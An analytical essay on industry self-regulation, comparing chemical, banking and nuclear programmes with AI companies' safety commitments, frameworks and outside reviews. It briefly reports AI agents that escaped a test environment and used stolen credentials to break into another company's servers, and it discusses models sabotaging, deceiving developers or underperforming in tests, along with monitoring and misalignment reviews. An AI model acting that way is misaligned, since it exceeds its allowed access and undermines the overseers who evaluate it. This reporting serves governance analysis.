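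In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American plants that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, and the study used reports from 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. These plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each firm by how far its plants' releases were above or below that estimate.

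The firms that joined were dirtier than similar firms to begin with, and they improved no faster than firms that stayed out. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. With that control, however, they could estimate the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore decent evidence that the programme did not help, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

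Industry-wide emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. In one model, the annual rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points at firms outside Responsible Care, but by only about 2 at member firms. The programme may have turned critics' attention toward firms that hadn't joined, or members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were. Either way, members' own progress is a poor measure of the programme. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports a 6 percent reduction in hazardous air pollutants in *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, but that figure needs a comparison with companies outside the programme.

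King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. Bad performers gain the most from joining an association that can't keep them out, because membership makes them look like everyone else. They can then adopt the codes on paper and save the cost of following them. A trade association can also protect its members more cheaply by improving the industry's image than by cleaning up. A chemical company that cheats loses only if somebody notices, whereas fishermen who break an agreement to limit their catch run out of fish either way.

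Later research supports the finding on pollution but suggests that the programme reduced accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates a reduction of 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants by one method and 0.66 by another. Both estimates show a benefit, but they are too far apart to establish its size. Perhaps companies took the safety codes more seriously because an explosion damages their own plant and makes the news, while a slow release of solvent mostly harms the neighbours.

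From 2005 the association required members to have an outside body certify them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136. This suggests that a lack of checking was not the main problem. By 2005 the association had replaced the codes with what a defender of the programme, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), called "a modernized management system". An auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without learning whether it pollutes less, and cannot fail a plant for its emissions if the standard sets no limit on them.

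### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, a bank needed the same capital for every ordinary corporate loan, however risky the borrower. This encouraged banks to choose riskier loans, which paid more interest. The Basel II agreement, which took effect in 2007, let a bank use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default and hold less capital against loans to safer borrowers.

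In Germany, supervisors examined a bank's model before approving it. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and after approval it had to test the model every year. This was expensive, and only 45 of the 1,603 German banks studied in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) applied. Those 45 made about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the models a few at a time, which created something close to an experiment. Suppose a company borrows from two large banks, and both estimate its chance of defaulting in the next year. That chance doesn't depend on which bank lent the money. At the first bank, supervisors have approved the model, so a higher estimate means the bank needs more capital. At the second, approval is still pending, so the estimate has no effect on capital. If the banks were only trying to be accurate,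 their estimates should be about the same.

Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of a company's chance of default were 22 to 29 percent lower when those estimates determined how much capital the bank needed. If a bank whose estimate didn't affect its capital gave a company a 0.38 percent chance of default, which was the median, a bank whose estimate did would typically give it about 0.27 to 0.30 percent and need 12.5 to 17.5 percent less capital. A rough calculation suggests that, across all the loans under approved models, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent, if they had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates.

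The understatement lasted through the recovery, until the data ended in 2012, and it was worse at banks that were short of capital. This suggests it was not just an honest failure to predict the financial crisis. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under approved models than on their other loans, so they seem to have known that these loans were risky.

Banks probably did not lower their risk estimates by crudely changing the numbers. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new system, the loan's estimated default risk did not change significantly. The problem was worse in new lending. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about a percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues say they are not describing fraud. A model that predicted defaults well can stop doing so once a bank's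 capital requirement depends on it. For example, a loan officer who has heard something worrying about a borrower, but can't easily document it, has less reason to put it into the model if doing so costs the bank money.

The reform also favoured large banks. Those that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that did not, because they needed less capital and smaller banks couldn't afford the system. The rule therefore weakened oversight and helped the biggest firms, two effects that people who argue about the direction of capture tend to treat as alternatives.

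It is less clear whether this was capture. The rule was meant to match capital to risk, but the two diverged in the banks' favour, which meets the first two parts of the three-part test. But Behn and colleagues do not trace who wanted model-based rules, and the supervisors do not seem to have taken the banks' side. The supervisors delayed models they doubted and approved others whose faults they couldn't see. The later Basel III agreement kept the models but gave banks less freedom in designing them. Researchers could find the problem only because the German central bank had collected risk estimates and loan outcomes from many banks, which let them compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower.

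### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated and told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict government ones. That December the companies that ran American reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the best short account of how INPO works in 2011, when it examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

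At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that inspection alone. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing the report. While at the plant, they also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting, which government agencies often can't do.

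Each plant got a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them all the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards INPO recognized the plants that got a 1, which a former industry executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

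Poor grades could cost operators money as well as embarrass them. The operators insured their plants through a company they owned jointly, which could see INPO's grades and charged well-rated plants less. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance, though none had tried to leave.

INPO also had the government behind it. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response still did not satisfy it. The concerns then led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order the plant to shut. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's own pressure had not been enough until the NRC closed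 the plant, although people in the industry remember the episode as the moment INPO showed its power. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main history of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase that King and Lenox quote in explaining why INPO did better than Responsible Care.

The National Commission reports that since the 1980s the industry had greatly reduced emergency reactor shutdowns and cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth. Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in safety. He may well be right, but the evidence is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care, because every operator belonged to INPO and there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC, the insurers and fear of another accident also gave operators reasons to improve safety in the same years.

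INPO has critics too. It shows a plant's results only to company executives and site managers, although it tells the NRC about serious problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that INPO depends on the industry for funding. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the NRC itself leaned toward the industry and had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. If so, the NRC was a weaker threat to the industry than Rees thought.

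INPO still operates, with about 375 staff. According to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026 with a section by INPO, INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short visits in 2025. Since 2021 it has sent smaller teams to plants that perform well and concentrated on those that don't. The news agency NucNet reported that the NRC's ratings for 2025 put 90 of 95 reactors in the top category and none in the bottom three.

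The government's side of the arrangement is changing faster. The NRC is rewriting its regulations under a presidential order and has revised how it oversees reactors. In a September letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of 27 rule changes on safety and independent oversight. Some of the old rules may have been needlessly strict. But if the NRC became less willing to close a plant, INPO's private grades would probably matter less.

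Self-policing has gone badly where the government stepped back. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after firms such as Bear Stearns had failed, its chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". The Environmental Protection Agency left power companies to manage toxic coal ash under their own voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

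### European standards for AI

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these duties are broad. For example, a company must reduce risks to an "acceptable" level and use data good enough for the purpose. European standards bodies are to supply the details in harmonised standards, technical documents they write at the European Commission's request.

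Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume the company complies with the parts of the law the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove that it complies by other means. For some biometric systems, following the standards also lets a company assess itself instead of going to an outside body. The people who define acceptable risk in a standard therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice.

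In 2023 the Commission gave this work to two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. National standards bodies nominate the committee's experts, and most of the experts' employers pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members in *Bias Baked In* (2025). Of these, 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent came from civil society.

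Defenders of the system can reasonably point out that companies dominate most standards committees because they employ the engineers, and that a consultant does not necessarily speak for large AI companies. The experts write the drafts, but national standards bodies vote on them, and the EU pays for consumer groups and trade unions to take part. The Commission can refuse to list a weak standard, or write its own specifications if the committee fails to deliver a good one. A count of seats also doesn't show what the members did with them. To find that out, researchers would have to compare drafts, as Wagner and colleagues did for air pollution rules.

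Who gets a seat on the standards committee is still a more serious worry for AI than for, say, the width of a plug. Engineers can test whether a plug fits, but how much discrimination to accept from a hiring system is a political judgement, and a busy charity can't send someone to years of technical meetings to argue about it.

The committee has also been slow. It missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and the first of the main standards, on companies' quality management, reached public consultation only that October. CEN and CENELEC then let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed some standards to skip a final vote. These measures were understandable, but they gave outsiders fewer chances to object. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were not ready.

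### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. Until harmonised standards exist for these models, a developer can show compliance by following a code of practice. Following the code doesn't give the developer the full presumption of conformity, but a developer that ignores it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

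Independent experts, not AI developers, drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, who published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, complained that developers had better access than other participants. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most others had to submit questions in large online meetings and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

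The text did change in ways that some developers wanted. The first draft would have required makers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they might consider. The final version, published in July 2025, requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies also have to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over which of those they investigate further.

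This is a real shift, and the companies had a motive for it. They also had a respectable legal argument, because the Act reserves these duties for risks specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate. The chairs needed to know whether a test was feasible, so extra workshops with developers were to be expected. The campaigners showed unequal access, which is a reason to look harder, but they did not show that it caused the change. Some demanding requirements also survived: makers of the most advanced models must, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators, and they must report serious incidents to the authorities.

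By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The developers' duties under the EU AI Act began that month, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

### What separates the better cases from the worse

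The clearest difference between INPO and Responsible Care is that someone outside the industry could shut down a nuclear plant. Andrew King, looking back on this research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that effective programmes rely on clear, impartial evaluation and on outside pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that evaluation does little by itself. The German banks had a regulator with real power and an approval process, but they still understated their risks because the regulator's main evidence about a loan was the bank's own estimate. So a regulator also needs a way to check what is happening without relying on the company's word.

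Industry-written standards work better when a failure hurts the companies themselves. Nuclear operators shared an insurer and expected the public to blame all of them for the next meltdown. By contrast, a bank that held too little capital saved money every year and might never bear the loss. The programme's host also matters. The National Commission wanted any oil industry version of INPO to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, because the institute had long lobbied against stricter safety rules.

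Frontier developers resemble nuclear operators in that there are few of them and a disaster at one would damage them all. In other ways they are more like oil companies, which the commission thought would find it harder to run a body like INPO. Developers, like oil companies, compete with each other and guard their technical secrets. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so they had less to hide from visiting engineers.

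Europe's arrangements for AI meet some of these conditions. The Commission can fine a developer and, in serious cases, order it to withdraw a model. The code also requires outside evaluators, which could give the Commission information that doesn't come only from the developer. The code is weaker on the standard itself, because each company decides what level of risk it will accept, though it has to justify its choice. The Commission can therefore check fairly easily whether a company stayed within its own limit, but has much less basis for judging whether the limit was adequate.

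## Whether AI companies keep the safety commitments they write

Under the EU's code, a developer that ignores its own risk limit has to answer to the Commission. No one had the power to enforce the promises AI companies made before the code. The companies made two sets of promises to governments, in 2023 and 2024. The leading developers also wrote safety frameworks, which they have revised several times since.

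### Promises to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
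4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated content;
6. report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
7. research the risks that AI poses to society;
8. use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. At first the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. When the second group joined, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

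The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. The signatories agreed to publish a framework and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, but the White House list had contained no similar promise to stop.

### Grading the White House promises

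In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60 percent.

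Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. This protection matters because a thief who copies the weights of a dangerous model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, but a zero meant only that Wang and colleagues had found no adequate public evidence. Companies have a good reason not to publish details of their security, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish how they were keeping their commitments. Some of the companies with zeros also develop few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

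The scores could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues relied entirely on what companies published about themselves, and the White House had set up no way to check compliance. Some promises were also so vague that a company could hardly fail to keep them. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. Nor does a high score show that a promise changed anything, since many of these companies might have tested their models anyway. The average is best read as a measure of how much companies had disclosed, and it is poor for promises made so publicly.

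Later assessments covered somewhat different questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, graded eight companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 and gave none of them better than a C+. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by the evaluation group METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents working inside those companies could act against their developers' wishes. Assessors working with companies in this way could settle questions that public documents can't, such as whether a company has a programme to catch insiders who try to steal its model weights.

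### What the frameworks leave to the companies

The frameworks are more detailed than the promises to governments, so it should be easier to tell whether a company has followed one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI rewrote its equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

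Each company sets its own danger thresholds. One of Anthropic's concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has two levels, "high" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier and "critical" for models that could open up new ones. Google DeepMind uses what it calls critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The companies also decide most of what happens next:

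| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether a model has reached a threshold | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, with outside review in some cases | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's own staff and governance bodies |
| Who may change the text | The board, after consulting an outside trust | Company leaders, advised by the same safety group | Google |
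| What follows a breach | An internal investigation, with serious cases going to the board | An internal investigation and correction | Internal oversight, with no outside penalty |

The trust in Anthropic's column is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. It gives Anthropic's policy a check by people outside management, which the other two frameworks lack. Anthropic also forbids retaliation against staff who report a breach and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe, so it has the same weakness as the certificates chemical companies obtained for their management systems.

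A threshold can be hard to judge even for someone with full access. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is probably the cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

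Nobody could measure that figure directly. Someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and how much of any speed-up came from automation rather than from more staff or chips. Honest experts could easily disagree. If they did, Anthropic's leaders, who have a large commercial interest in the answer, would decide.

### Loosening and tightening the text

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

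The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The public acknowledgement is a real constraint, because OpenAI can't use the clause secretly without breaking its own framework. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose each of ten developers adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster. Each can truthfully say that it adds only one point to the nine from the others, but together they create a risk of about ten percent.

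The same rewrite removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and its instructions for model behavior. Not every change loosened the text, since OpenAI also named new areas for research, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests.

Google DeepMind's revisions mostly added to its framework. The February 2025 version included recommended security levels for model weights and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. The September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, the kind of risk OpenAI had just dropped, and extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. But Google said in February that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

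Anthropic has revised its policy most often, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes:

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two | Mostly tighter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring one security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Looser |
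| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause; added regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined the threshold for AI research more precisely | Little change, according to Anthropic |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

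Some of the loosening came just before a rule was due to apply. The change to the security standard took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic called the change minor, and few companies could stop a determined spy on their own staff. Still, without the change, Anthropic would have had to meet a harder standard.

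The six-month interval has a similar history. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had fallen short in a few places. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these failures had created little risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. It also deserves credit for reporting them, since no outsider would have noticed. But it responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval from three months to six, saying that three months led to rushed work. Six months may be the right interval, but a company can always stay within its own rules if it can extend a deadline after missing it.

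Even when Anthropic clarified its wording in version 3.1, it chose the less cautious meaning. Version 3.0 had described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI progress had doubled in speed or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic settled on the first, though a company that wanted an early warning would have chosen the second. Doubling the speed of progress is usually harder because, as Anthropic itself notes, doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double what comes out.

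### What became of the pledge to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

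The February 2026 rewrite removed it. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued more fully that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to doing the latter alone.

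Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its rivals. For example, if it has a model that crosses the threshold for AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its closest rival were four months behind, the promise would require a delay of at most about four months, however dangerous the model was.

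The argument about competition is serious, and many people who worry about AI accept it. A pause by one company might accomplish very little. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its pledge was valuable because it applied regardless of what they did. Every other developer can make the same argument, citing Anthropic as one of the rivals it must keep up with. The change also fits poorly with the Seoul promise, which contained no exception for competitors.

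Anthropic seems to have withdrawn the pledge before having to honour it, since it says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have had to pause while others raced ahead. The policy had always allowed for changes, but critics had understood the pledge as binding, partly because Anthropic employees had described it to them that way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the AI companies closely, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. If a company can cancel a promise before it becomes hard to keep, outsiders mostly learn from the promise what the company intends at the time, even if the company is sincere.

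The timing of the rewrite doesn't help Anthropic's case, because the company was clearly getting closer to the point where its old rules would impose a burden. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case that Anthropic was controlling the risks, not a pause, and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

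The new version also created duties that Anthropic could publicly fail to meet. It has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its board and the trust must approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, though it calls these "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on biological weapons, and compared the results with those of the outsiders it pays to look for such flaws. The research was difficult, and Anthropic had given itself only moderate odds of success.

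Late in 2026 Anthropic took some steps that seemed to follow its old policy. It told the Financial Times that it had activated part of the policy, according to a summary by the Swedish news site Techkoll (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

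Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause training, Anthropic paused public model releases. That counts against the idea that it dropped the pledge so that it would never have to slow down. But a company that has stopped releasing models to the public can still train stronger ones and use them internally, and Anthropic can end this pause whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

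### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The risk reports let outsiders test whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound. In the spring, METR (2026) found in its original review of the February 2026 report that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

In October three METR researchers reviewed the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage, rather than because of Anthropic's training methods or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"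 and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

None of this shows that Anthropic breached its policy, which allows the case for safety to rest heavily on the limits of its models' abilities while the danger is only plausible. That case weakens as the models become more capable, but Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting the standard of a "strong argument" that its models won't commit sabotage. If METR is right about the methods, the company could fail to meet that standard without noticing.

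The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It did neither, and they say its feedback did not change their conclusions. A review this critical is decent evidence that the company tolerates criticism, although readers can't know what reviewers would write if the company had no veto.

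METR had much more access for its next review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A vague threshold invites this kind of disagreement, and under the policy the company's judgement prevails. Readers can't easily decide who is right because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

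Anthropic has committed to obtaining a full outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for AI research and the public report has significant redactions. The company's own people can decide whether each condition is met. In April, the trust gained the power to request a review whenever it wants one, which partly addresses this problem.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are often the first to know when a company breaks a promise, so it matters how companies treat those who talk to outsiders. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

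The outside organisation was METR, at least in Korbak's case. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and had given him no further details.

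*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", while the researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

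The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which rules they broke, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a trade secret or something METR needed to know. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a sensible rule on confidential material and enforce it most strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. An independent reviewer could investigate by comparing the material METR received with OpenAI's rules and with how it treated similar cases.

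The dismissals probably make OpenAI's promises harder to check. An engineer who sees that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with an evaluator may well say less to the next evaluator, even if the three did break a rule. Boeing's authorized representatives had a duty to the FAA and still kept quiet about MCAS. A researcher at an AI company usually has no such duty and can't invoke a regulator's authority when a manager objects.

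### Whether a broken promise can be capture

An AI company that drops a pledge or rewrites its own safety framework is not engaging in regulatory capture, even if the change makes the public less safe, because no regulation has changed. People can criticize the company's conduct without calling it capture. A pledge is relevant to capture only if it displaces a rule that a government would otherwise have made, or if a government adopts it as the rule.

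The White House commitments are the most obvious example of voluntary promises that may have displaced regulation. The companies offered to follow them until regulation arrived, and more than three years later Congress was still debating a law on frontier AI. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the voluntary promises stayed in place. A critic could say that these promises made the problem look as if it had already been dealt with. Wei and colleagues interviewed an executive at an American advocacy group who was concerned about a similar outcome, in which regulation goes no further than industry policing itself.

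The other reading is that the promises filled a gap Congress might have left even without them, since it had many reasons not to legislate, including disagreement about what a law should contain. Some of the companies have also asked for laws on the subjects of their own promises. Amodei, for instance, describes the voluntary steps in his November essay as first moves toward legislation on testing, auditing and outside evaluators. A company trying to prevent a law wouldn't normally publish an outline of one, though it might if it expected a law anyway and preferred its own version.

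Which reading is right depends on what lawmakers would have done without the promises. Suppose a law would bring the public a net benefit of 60 a year and a voluntary promise brings 20. If no law was coming, the promise is a gain of 20. If the promise stops a law that would otherwise have passed, the public gets 20 instead of 60 and loses 40. Let *p* be the chance that it stops a law. The expected gain is

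20 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 20 − 60*p*,

which is positive only if *p* is less than a third. In this invented case, even a promise that its makers kept perfectly would do harm if it had a 50 percent chance of heading off a law.

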